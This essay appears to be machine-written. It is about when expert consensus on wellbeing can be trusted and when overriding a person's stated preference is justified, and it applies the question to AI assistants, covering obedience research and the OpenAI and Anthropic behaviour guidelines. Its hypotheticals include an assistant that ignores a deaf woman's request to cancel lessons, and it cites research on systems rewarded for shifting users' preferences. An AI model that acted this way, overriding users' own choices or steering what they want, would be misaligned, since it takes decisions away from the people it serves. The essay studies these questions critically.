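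Medical practices that begin with a good trial mostly last, while those that doctors adopt without one fail much more often when someone later tests them. John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of medical research at Stanford, explained in an interview with Ipaktchian (2012) that doctors took up many of the failed practices long ago on thin evidence or none. Heart guidelines show the same pattern. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014), recommendations based on expert opinion had about three times the odds of being downgraded, reversed or dropped in a later guideline as those based on several trials.

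Weakly supported recommendations are common. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* reports that 46% of the recommendations in 76 heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024 rested on expert opinion, and 14% on the best grade of evidence. Even a strongly worded recommendation can rest on weak evidence. In the national guidelines that *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examined, 96 of the 151 strong recommendations had only weak studies or no studies behind them.

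These figures are about treatments that did not work. There seems to be no comparable count of how often a profession overruled the people it served and was wrong about what was good for them.

### What agreement is evidence of

The philosopher Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that agreement among experts is good evidence when their knowledge explains it better than luck, a shared bias, or a decision to speak with one voice. Leading American geneticists made such a decision in 1956, when they signed a joint report on atomic radiation that hid serious disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and that the public could not cope with uncertainty.

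Miller thinks this is likely when three conditions hold, and more likely the more fully they hold. The experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by the claims they agree on. Several different kinds of evidence must seem to support the same conclusion, and no contrary evidence can be ignored. The experts must also be socially diverse.

The consensus at the Milan congress was weak in three ways. The delegates voted for the "pure oral" method but would not define which signs it allowed. Their evidence was mostly the performance of pupils at two local schools. Almost all of the delegates could hear, and more than half came from one country.

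Miller argues that diversity matters even when the evidence seems good. In an imaginary case, every kind of study finds that secondhand smoke is harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for all of them. The studies are the same as before, but the funding now explains their agreement better than the truth of their finding does.

Diversity is not enough either, as the history of stomach ulcers shows. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid, although a few researchers suspected bacteria. An eminent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies had more to gain from selling antacids for years than from selling a single course of antibiotics. These influences were largely unrelated, but they all favoured the same mistake. In 1984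 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself to get his colleagues' attention.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how someone who knows too little to judge the evidence directly can choose between two experts who disagree. They can check whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, though a practised debater can sound well informed without being so. They can also ask how many other experts agree, but a guru's thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion if they would have believed anything the guru said. Credentials have a similar weakness, since they largely show that established experts approve of someone.

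Interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right town can look up on the day and see whether the prediction was correct. The Milan congress made this kind of prediction about how its pupils would speak after leaving school, and Binet and Simon didn't need to know anything about teaching to check it.

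Goldman's layperson is choosing between experts, but in most of the disputes over wellbeing, at least one side was made up of people who had no credentials and claimed to know only what their own lives were like. Someone who compared qualifications would have sided with the hearing teachers every time.

### Six checks

The cases suggest six questions that an outsider could have asked before the decisive evidence arrived. "Yes" is the reassuring answer to each.

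1. Did the experts hear the people concerned? This requires more than letting them speak in a section of their own, as at Paris in 1900.
2. Does the measure of success track what matters to those people? Oral teachers listened for clear speech, and Halsted looked for cancer near the scar, because both were easy to observe.
3. Was there a fair comparison? Usually this means similar people who had different treatment. For facilitated communication, it meant showing the two people at the keyboard different pictures.
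4. Did the experts judge independently? Large numbers do not guarantee it. *In the Literature* (2013) even lists a crowded field among the signs that a finding is more likely to be false. When many teams chase one result, some will get it by chance.
5. Do the experts answer objections without pointing to the objector's condition? If failure to speak proves that a child's brain is weak, no number of silent children can count against the method.
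6. Could the experts give up the practice at little cost to themselves? Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, warn that supporters of an entrenched practice may misread or distort the evidence about it. An oral teacher who could not sign had a career to lose.

The table applies the checks to the five mistaken views and to a sound one, that children should be vaccinated against polio and measles. Most psychologists never supported facilitated communication, so its row describes the schools and clinics that adopted it.

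| View, and when | People heard? | Right measure? | Fair comparison? | Independent? | Objections answered? | Cheap to give up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oralism, 1900 | No: deaf section ignored | No: clear speech | No | No: schools deferred to Milan | No: teachers blamed pupils | No: teachers' careers |
| Homosexuality as illness, 1955 | No | No: unchecked "cures" | No: patients only | No: shared theory | No: gay critics counted as ill | No: analysts offered cures |
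| Radical mastectomy, 1965 | No | No: recurrence in the chest | No | Doubtful: one theory | Mostly: the dispute was about survival | No: surgeons' main operation |
| High-dose chemotherapy, 1993 | Yes | Partly: tumours shrank | No: fitter patients | Doubtful: same early results | Partly: supporters blamed insurers' greed | No: clinics provided it |
| Facilitated communication, 1993 | Apparently | No: fluent sentences | Only just: first tests failed | No: same hidden error | No: supporters cited autism | No: families' conversations |
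| Polio and measles vaccination, today | Partly: through parents | Yes: paralysis, deaths | Yes | Yes: many countries | Partly: some doctors just call parents ignorant | Partly: makers profit, but governments pay |

The vaccination row rests on unusually good evidence. In 1954 researchers randomly gave about 400,000 American schoolchildren either Jonas Salk's polio vaccine or a dummy injection. Polio paralysed 115 of the children who had the dummy injection and 33 of a nearly equal number who had the vaccine. Health authorities have also shown that they can drop a vaccine. In 1999 doctors began reporting blocked bowels in babies who had received a new vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. American officials suspended its use within months, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

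The clearest difference between the sound view and the mistaken ones is whether they had been tested in a fair comparison. The next clearest is how success was measured. Whether the people affected were heard is a much weaker guide, because two of the mistaken views seemed to meet that standard. Patients campaigned for high-dose chemotherapy, and facilitated communication seemed to give people who could not speak a voice for the first time.

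The table's neat fit is weak evidence that the checks work, because the questions come from the same cases it scores and whoever fills it in knows how each case ended. A proper test would give people descriptions of many old practices, including forgotten ones that held up, without revealing the outcomes, and see whether the checks picked out the failures. The heart guidelines provide some independent support for the third check. But Ruchon and colleagues tried four statistical methods and found no feature of a trial, such as its size, that predicted whether later evidence would contradict it. They had only 35 reversals and had started with good trials, so they could easily have missed a predictor.

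### Where the checks mislead

A consensus can fail nearly every check and still be the best guess available. In 1900 a woman with breast cancer could have noticed that nobody had fairly compared Halsted's operation with a smaller one. But she had no good evidence for the smaller operation, and Halsted's recurrence figures looked far better than his rivals'. A sceptic who refused surgery because of the checks in the table would have made a terrible mistake. The failed checks did justify running a trial and telling women that the question was open.

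Good treatments fail some of the checks too. *Patient-important outcomes in systematic reviews* examined 290 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, and rated the evidence as high quality for only 12% of the outcomes that matter to patients. If weak evidence about such outcomes were enough to condemn a treatment, most of medicine would be suspect. Some treatments also have effects so large that no randomised trial is needed. Insulin, for example, kept children with type 1 diabetes alive when nearly all of them had previously died soon after diagnosis.

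Experts are sometimes right that a person objects because of their condition, as can happen with anorexia. Giving this explanation should count against experts only when they have no separate evidence that the condition has this effect, as was often true of the oralists.

The sixth check, for financial interests, flags almost everyone. Surgeons earn their living from operations that save lives as well as from useless ones. Interests can also push people towards the truth, as when insurers who wanted to save money said that the evidence for transplants was weak. A financial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it, and if that evidence supports the consensus, the interest matters much less.

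The number of people who reached a conclusion separately also doesn't show whether their evidence was independent. Facilitators became convinced without copying one another, but they were all making the same unconscious movements, so hundreds of separate observations repeated the same mistake. Miller's demand for different kinds of evidence addresses this problem better than counting people does, since a single message-passing test was more informative than any number of further typing sessions.

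### The same checks in a crank's hands

An opponent of vaccines can recite all six, saying, for example, that doctors ignore parents, drug companies make money, officials repeat one another, and anyone who objects gets called hysterical. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* describes a milder version of the problem. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga has argued that people should have "little confidence in the effectiveness of medical interventions". Leading medical authorities have said similar things for a century, but readers may be inclined to group him with anti-vaccine activists and naturopaths. Cranks and serious critics can sound much the same, so the wording of a complaint doesn't show which of them is making it.

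One answer is to apply the same checks to the rival view. The modern scare about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine began with a 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, which studied twelve children and had no comparison group. Lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers were paying Wakefield. The journal retracted the paper in 2010. The checks raise far more doubts about this alternative than about the medical consensus. By contrast, the combined system that Gallaudet proposed in place of oralism held up fairly well.

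Critics also differ in how they respond once the test they asked for has been done. It was reasonable in 1998 to want more research on vaccines and autism. Anders Hviid and colleagues later followed 657,461 Danish children and found no more autism among those who had the MMR vaccine than among those who did not. A critic who wanted a fair comparison now has one, and should change their mind or identify a specific flaw in it. Someone who keeps asking for a study after getting it is acting like the facilitators who blamed each failed test on nerves. If Fisher's trial had contradicted Rose Kushner's claim about smaller operations, she would have had to give it up.

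The existence of dissenters shows little about how strong a consensus is. Miller notes that a few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, and that their colleagues shut them out, but still counts the causal link as a consensus view. We would expect colleagues to exclude dissenters whether the dissenters were wrong or were right before everyone else. Goldman similarly argues that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists if there were more of them, because creationists depend more heavily on what a few leaders say.

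These answers will not stop a determined crank from claiming that somebody faked the comparison, and occasionally somebody has. Werner Bezwoda's trials of high-dose chemotherapy would have passed the third check for any patient who looked them up in 1998, and it took auditors with access to hospital records to expose him. A layperson can ask whether a fair comparison exists and whether other teams have repeated it, but has to rely on other experts to find out whether the patients were real.

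## Weighing expert opinion against a stated preference

Someone who has checked a consensus for signs of shared error still has to decide how far to trust it and whether to act on it when the person concerned objects. Two formulas help by showing which assumptions these decisions depend on. Nobody can measure most of their inputs, so the figures below are illustrative.

### How many opinions a consensus contains

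Part of each expert's error is shared with colleagues, perhaps because they read the same textbooks or saw the same misleading demonstration. The rest is the expert's own. Averaging many opinions cancels the private errors but leaves the shared ones. A large group whose errors tend to go together therefore carries only as much information as a smaller group of experts who judge independently. If n experts are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), the size of that smaller group is

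n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

By one count, 160 experts voted for speech over signs at Milan. If r is 0.1, that many experts are as informative as about 9.5 independent ones, and if r is 0.5, as about two. Adding more experts helps little, because the equivalent number of independent experts can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to about two. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind and describes them as "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reaches the same limit of 1/r for cases where there are no grounds for distinguishing between the experts.

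An assistant that consults other AI models has the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine together gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The three pairs with the most similar errors each came from two different companies, so consulting another company's model does little to guard against shared errors.

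In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models counted as only about two independent votes on similar questions. The figure rose to between 2.3 and 3.75 when they compared the models' answers with the whole spread of human opinion rather than with the majority answer. The number of independent opinions in a group therefore depends on what the group is trying to estimate.

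These studies could compare the models' answers with human answers. Disputes about wellbeing often have no comparable benchmark until decades later, so an outsider has to guess r from signs such as shared training or a single source of evidence. The outsider should therefore try several values.

The choice of r can greatly change how confident we should be. Suppose each expert is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. Each independent "yes" then multiplies the odds by 7/3. Nine independent experts saying "yes" make that answer almost certain, but two make it only about 84% likely. If the person concerned says "no", and is as reliable as one expert and independent of the others, the two-expert figure falls to 70%. This is only a rough guide, because the formula applies to averaging estimates, not counting votes. But it shows how one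 person's objection can matter even when 160 experts agree.

### When the odds justify overriding

Overriding someone's stated preference helps them if the experts are right about their case and harms them if the experts are wrong. Either way, they lose the chance to decide for themselves. Overriding is therefore worthwhile only if the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm and this loss of choice combined.

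Let p be the chance that the expert view is right for this person, G the gain if it is, L the loss if it is not, and c the cost to the person of being overridden. Compared with letting the person have their way, overriding is worth pG − (1 − p)L − c on average. That is above zero only if

p > (L + c) / (G + L)

| Case | G | L | c | Override only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.70 |
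| Lasting harm if the experts are wrong | 10 | 30 | 4 | 0.85 |
| The person doesn't mind | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Losing the decision costs as much as the experts could gain for them | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Seizing a man about to cross an unsafe bridge | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.002 |

The 84% confidence from the earlier example is enough to override the stated preference when the stakes are equal, but not quite enough when a mistake would do lasting harm. In the fourth case, no amount of confidence is enough.

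The chance p applies to one person, so it can be low even when the science is certain. If excellent trials show that a treatment helps 70% of patients, and nobody can tell in advance which ones, p is 0.70 for each patient, however many experts agree.

Oral teachers were too confident, but their bigger mistake was probably about L. Many saw no harm in keeping signs from a child, which amounts to setting L at zero. With G at 10 and c at 4, that lowers the threshold to 0.40, so a teacher could have had serious doubts about the oral method and still thought the ban worth trying. Once we count language deprivation as a lasting harm, the threshold rises to 0.85 or more.

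The person who wants to override a stated preference usually also estimates G, L and c, and may do so badly. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), some participants decided which payment schedules others could choose from. They often removed the impatient options, even though they could have given advice instead, and believed they were helping. They seemed to want others to live up to their ideals, rather than to protect them from temptations they struggled with themselves. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) represents this with a number between 0 and 1 for how much weight an intervener puts on their own preference. An intervener with a high number may sincerely believe they are estimating someone else's good while relying mostly on their own preferences.

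Better data would help, but planners would need a lot of it. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, studied a planner who can either require a treatment or let people choose for themselves. To decide well, the planner has to know what different people want and how often people with each set of preferences choose badly. Manski and Sheshinski conclude that planners rarely know this much, and add that planners make reasoning mistakes too.

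### Why informing usually does better

An expert who informs people instead of overriding them gives up part of the gain but avoids most of the harm. If the stakes are equal and p is 0.8, which is comfortably above the threshold, overriding is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 4 = 2.

Now suppose the expert explains the evidence and leaves the choice to the person. Of the people the advice would help, 60% take it. Of those it would harm, only 20% do, because many of them know something about their own lives that makes it a bad idea. Listening makes everyone worse off by 0.5. Informing is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.9, nearly twice as much as overriding. Informing remains better than overriding as long as more than about 36% of the people whom the advice would help take it.

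Overriding is better if the gain is large enough. With G at 50 and everything else the same, overriding is worth 34 and informing only 23. Overriding is also better when people cannot use the information, as in delirium, or when there is no time to give it. But when there is time, informing first still allows overriding later, and the person's response may change the estimate of p. If a man asks for the best vape and then mentions that he smokes a pack a day, the case for refusing him is much weaker.

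Researchers have begun to build this trade-off into assistants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that considers the burden on the user of reading a question, writing an answer or receiving the wrong help. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on conversations with a simulated user. The assistant could guess what the user meant, answer several possible meanings or ask a question. The researchers told it the penalty for each question and each word, and rewarded it for accuracy minus those penalties. If the penalty for questions is low, such an assistant might ask the man whether he already smokes. If it is high, the assistant might give a short answer that covers both smokers and newcomers. But both systems aim to find out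 what the user wants, and a user may clearly want something harmful.

### Should robots be obedient?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modelled a person giving orders to a robot (any automated system) that can obey or do something else. Each option has features, such as price or comfort, and the person's preferences are the weights they give to those features. The person knows these weights and orders good options more often than bad ones, but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot's only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it has to infer the weights from the orders.

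A robot that always obeys can do only as well as the orders it receives, but one that combines the evidence from all its orders so far can sometimes do better. If someone has asked for decaf on nineteen evenings and asks for ordinary coffee on the twentieth, they may well have misspoken. Milli and colleagues prove that, if the robot's model of the person is right, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless the person never makes mistakes. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, though the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

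The result can reverse when the robot's list of features is incomplete. In simulations, robots with incomplete lists sometimes did worse than obedient ones. They also disobeyed more often than they should have, because an order that makes sense only because of a missing feature looks like a mistake.

Suppose a deaf woman asks her assistant to cancel the rest of her speech lessons. The assistant's model of her includes her job prospects and how easily she can talk to hearing people, but not how tiring she finds lip-reading or how much she enjoys signing with her friends. Based on those factors alone, she has nothing to gain by stopping, so the assistant decides that she has had a bad week and keeps the booking. Oral teachers considered similarly few factors, and they also treated a wish to sign as a weakness to overcome.

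Irrelevant features do much less harm than missing ones. They make the robot somewhat more obedient than it needs to be, but it still learns the right weights eventually. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test in which the robot starts by obeying, for example, ten orders. For each order, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same option. A robot with the right features should nearly always agree. If it often disagrees, it is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying.

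The test can detect orders that no weighting of the listed features could explain. It is less likely to detect a missing feature if the others suggest a plausible but wrong explanation, as when an assistant concludes that the woman wants to save money. Milli and colleagues hope that robots will eventually judge well when to disobey, but advise designers to err on the side of obedience until then.

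Their robot knows less than the person does about what matters. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models a helper that may override a human's instruction to prevent harm, much as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner into traffic. The case for disobedience is stronger here, because the owner does not want to be hit by a car. But Hornig also identifies "safety traps", in which the helper avoids harm forever and the human never reaches their goal. A guide dog that refused to cross any road would protect its owner from traffic but never get them to work.

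### Values or mistakes?

Even an assistant with a complete list of features would have to work out whether the woman stopped her lessons because of what she values or because she made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that her behaviour alone cannot settle this. They divide a person into a set of values and a "planner", which is everything that turns those values into actions, including biases and errors. They first show that for any set of values, some planner would turn them into exactly the behaviour we observe.

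Perhaps the woman cares more about easy conversation with her friends than about speech, and made a sensible choice. Or perhaps she wants to speak more than anything but lost heart because her progress was slow. Either way, she would stop going. Watching her miss more lessons, or even watching the rest of her life, would not show which explanation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even to an observer who can already predict what she would do in every situation.

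When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Here that rule favours absurd explanations. One is that she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. Another is that she wants nothing and acts mechanically. A third is that she wants the opposite of everything she does and is perfectly bad at getting it. Each needs only a description of her behaviour and one short rule. A believable explanation is longer because it also has to specify how strongly discouragement affects her, and when. And if we take any believable explanation and reverse both her values and how she acts on them, the result is about equally simple and fits just as well, but gets everything she wants backwards.

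Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, under a reasonable measure of simplicity. They conjecture, with only informal arguments, that believable explanations are more complicated. This is plausible, since people have studied human rationality for centuries without finding a simple rule for telling values from errors.

To choose an explanation, an observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to value or what counts as a mistake. People share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about one another's motives. Oral teachers assumed that any deaf person who could learn to speak would want to, so they would have read the woman's decision as discouragement.

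It would help to know how someone reached their decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player called Alice stays in the game when she could have folded. She may want to win Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. We could tell which if we could see whether her reasoning depended on the cards or on Bob's confidence. We can't read people's reasoning, so we usually have to ask them.

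However, an answer is also behaviour that we have to interpret. "I stopped because signing suits me better" could be an accurate report, or it could be sour grapes. To treat it as evidence, we have to assume that people usually know why they gave something up and are willing to tell us. That assumption is safer for a deaf adult who has tried both speech and signing than for Robert Spitzer's volunteers.

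### Newer results on inferring values

Later work has made progress by letting the observer make some assumptions. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which known biases sometimes made it easier to infer what someone wanted. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more to them.

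Mistakes about which options a person had can mislead in the same way. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts, and a robot wrongly assumes that the shopper could also see a cheap, dull packet with more peanuts. Because the shopper saw only the flashy packet, buying it is no evidence of a taste for flashy packaging. Likewise, the deaf woman may have stopped because the only lessons were during working hours.

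An assistant's model of human error will never be perfect, so it matters how much small flaws affect its conclusions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a tiny flaw can produce a huge error about what someone values, though their example requires a person who behaves oddly at exactly the moments the observer records. They also prove a limit on the average error if behaviour changes smoothly with values, so that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The limit shrinks in proportion to the model's error, and tests with people playing a spacecraft-landing game supported this optimistic result. The proof assumes that the data point to a single right answer, so it does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

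Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, found a further difficulty with people who give extra weight to the near future. For example, someone might count a reward one step away at half its value and a reward two steps away at a third. Joining a gym is worth −1 to them, exercising is worth −16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. Before joining, they value the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. Once they are members, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise.

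The woman could have enrolled in speech lessons and then stopped for the same reason. Neither choice would have been a mistake by her standards at the time, so an assistant that wants to respect her preferences has to decide whether to follow the ones she had when she enrolled or the ones she had when she quit. Skalse and Abate prove that, for people who discount the future this way, behaviour does not in general reveal enough to identify the best course of action.

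### Rights, trust and changing minds

The override formula does not account for rights. With the values in the table, it would justify seizing the man on the bridge even if the chance that this would be good for him were just over one in five hundred. Raising c does not fix this, because a large enough G always outweighs it. A soft paternalist would use the formula only when a choice is uninformed or involuntary.

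Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot that did everything it could to satisfy an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. They call this the "darker side" of the earlier result on obedience. They define overriding as putting someone in a situation where they act badly by their own values. The definition has no neutral starting point, so leaving an impulsive man impulsive can count as overriding him, just as manipulating him can. They acknowledge that their model does not capture ideas such as self-determination.

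The calculation also omits trust, except as part of c, the harm to one person on one occasion. A patient who expects her doctor to overrule her may stop mentioning symptoms, and her friends may do the same after hearing her story. An assistant that keeps second-guessing people will get fewer honest answers, and it needs those answers to estimate p. The problem is worse for a widely used assistant, because a flaw in it affects all its users at once.

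The models of Milli and colleagues and of Armstrong and Mindermann also treat a person's values as fixed. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) points out that inferring fixed preferences from behaviour cannot account for someone who switches from rock to electronic music simply because they changed their mind. An assistant can cause such changes too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that common training methods can reward a system for changing what people want, for example by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

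If preferences can change, someone has to decide which ones count. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), systems that learn by watching people favour the preferences people had at the start, systems that learn from ratings favour the preferences people have afterwards, and recommender systems favour whatever engages users now. One cautious proposal would let a system act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. This would rule out most manipulation, but it would also stop an assistant from pressing someone to continue lessons they would hate at twenty and be grateful for at forty.

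A person's reasons for changing a preference could help to decide whether the change deserves respect, but *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that standard models of preferences cannot represent reasons. Such models therefore struggle to tell a change for the better from an arbitrary one. The deaf woman might say that she used to think signing was second best, then met deaf people who argued and joked in it all evening, and realised how little she had been following at home. A standard model would record only that she used to rank speech first and now ranks signing first. An assistant that listened to her reasons could ask how much she follows in each language, and would have much better grounds for cancelling the lessons.

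## How expert views of wellbeing are built into AI assistants

When the deaf woman asks an assistant to cancel her speech lessons, it already has some idea of how valuable such lessons are. It learned this from text by teachers, doctors and deaf people, and its developer then trained it to handle such requests in a particular way. Experts do much of this later training by writing model answers and grading the assistant's attempts. A mistaken consensus can enter at any stage, and correcting it at one may leave it in place at the others.

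### From training text to product rules

A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text. Professionals write a lot of this text in journals, textbooks and hospital leaflets, and news stories repeat it. Patients also write on forums and blogs, so the model learns both the standard account and the complaints about it. But it learns little from people who were too ill, too young or too isolated to write, and it can learn old advice that stays online after experts change their minds.

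The developer then trains the model to favour some answers over others. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described how it did this for the view that a chatbot should not replace human company. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bars the assistant from any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". This is a "root" rule, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off.

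OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad replies for users who seem too attached to ChatGPT. The company checked its definitions with outside experts. Clinicians also wrote ideal replies to mental health messages and rated the model's replies. An automated grader then scored the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance. The updated GPT-5 complied with the guide 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

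Other rules operate outside the model. ChatGPT passes some sensitive conversations to a safer model and suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI has since added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT detect risks of suicide or violence that only become clear over time.

In one of the published examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them but says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". That is probably good advice for most lonely people, though the evidence is limited. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier. But the participants chose how much to use it, so they may have used it more because they were lonely.

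OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.35 million of its 900 million weekly users, though it warns that such conversations are hard to detect. A man who cannot leave his house, or who finds conversation exhausting, may have thought carefully about relying on a chatbot for company and still prefer it. A therapist who advised him to rely on it less could drop that advice after hearing about his life. ChatGPT can soften the advice, but he cannot turn off the rule behind it.

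### Two companies' written principles

In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, published a similar document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It mostly explains the values Anthropic hopes Claude will have and sets few fixed rules. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the text in training to generate examples and rank Claude's responses. Neither company's models fully follow its document. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

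| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Consider the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes | Push back politely on requests that seem to go against the user's best interests |
| Autonomy | Respect people's choices about their own lives, even harmful ones | Respect the user's final decision |
| Paternalism | Avoid lectures, needless warnings and condescension | Let users override as many instructions as possible |
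| Dependence | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection | Never undermine the desire for human relationships |
| Expert opinion | Follow the evidence, even against official bodies | Give views attention according to their acceptance and evidence |

The two documents mostly agree, and both stay close to soft paternalism. If someone plans a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude may express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs. If a woman asks ChatGPT whether to leave her boyfriend, it should help her think it through but not decide for her. If someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company, ChatGPT should write one without first raising the ethics.

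Anthropic and OpenAI differ more on dependence. Anthropic's standard is a version of informed preference, so Claude has to guess what the housebound man would think of his habit if he reflected on it. Users can also tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they only want to vent, provided there are no signs of risk. Askell and colleagues worry that a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation would teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the user. OpenAI's firmer rule has an advantage, because a user who is becoming dependent may be the last person to notice. But it also keeps favoring human company even if the user decides they no longer want it.

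Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid imposing a detailed theory of the good life. Anthropic tells Claude to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom", which it takes to include the view that flattery and isolation are harmful and that moralising is disrespectful. OpenAI tells its models to assume, unless there is evidence otherwise, that users have a weak preference for kindness, truth and self-actualisation. This assumption must never override instructions. These ideas are hard to object to, but they would not have prevented oralism, because its supporters also wanted to save people from isolation.

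The documents' guidance on what an assistant should do when experts may be wrong is therefore more important. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when this puts it "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. OpenAI wants its models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, describe other significant views fairly, and give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

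In 1900, oralism was widely accepted, at least among hearing teachers, despite poor evidence, although acceptance and evidence usually go together. Under the Model Spec, however, models should not avoid topics in ways that, at scale, could shut some viewpoints out of public life. An assistant following that rule would have had to mention deaf adults' views, though perhaps only in a sentence at the end of its answer.

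Anthropic's principle gives Claude more room to notice that an official view is weak, but also to be wrong, because a model that misreads a few studies can end up contradicting a sound guideline. A principle is also only one influence on a model's behaviour. If the people grading its answers mark it down for contradicting a guideline, it may learn not to, regardless of its constitution.

### Doctors as graders

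The most detailed public example of expert grading is HealthBench, a test of how well models answer questions about health. OpenAI built it with help from 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries (Arora et al., 2025). It contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric, and 48,562 criteria in all. A criterion might award points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or deduct them for naming a diagnosis too confidently.

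Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a reply meets and adds up the points. The score is that total divided by the most points a reply could earn. Developers can also use rubrics to train a model by rewarding it for higher scores, as Gunjal and colleagues (2025) did in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Rubrics make expert judgments visible, so critics can dispute a particular criterion. But in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya and colleagues (2025) object that HealthBench relies on doctors' opinions instead of the best clinical evidence, and so could turn regional habits and personal quirks into a standard. They propose tying rewards to clinical guidelines and updating the rewards as the guidelines change. That would remove many quirks, but it would also pass on any mistake in a guideline to every model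 trained this way.

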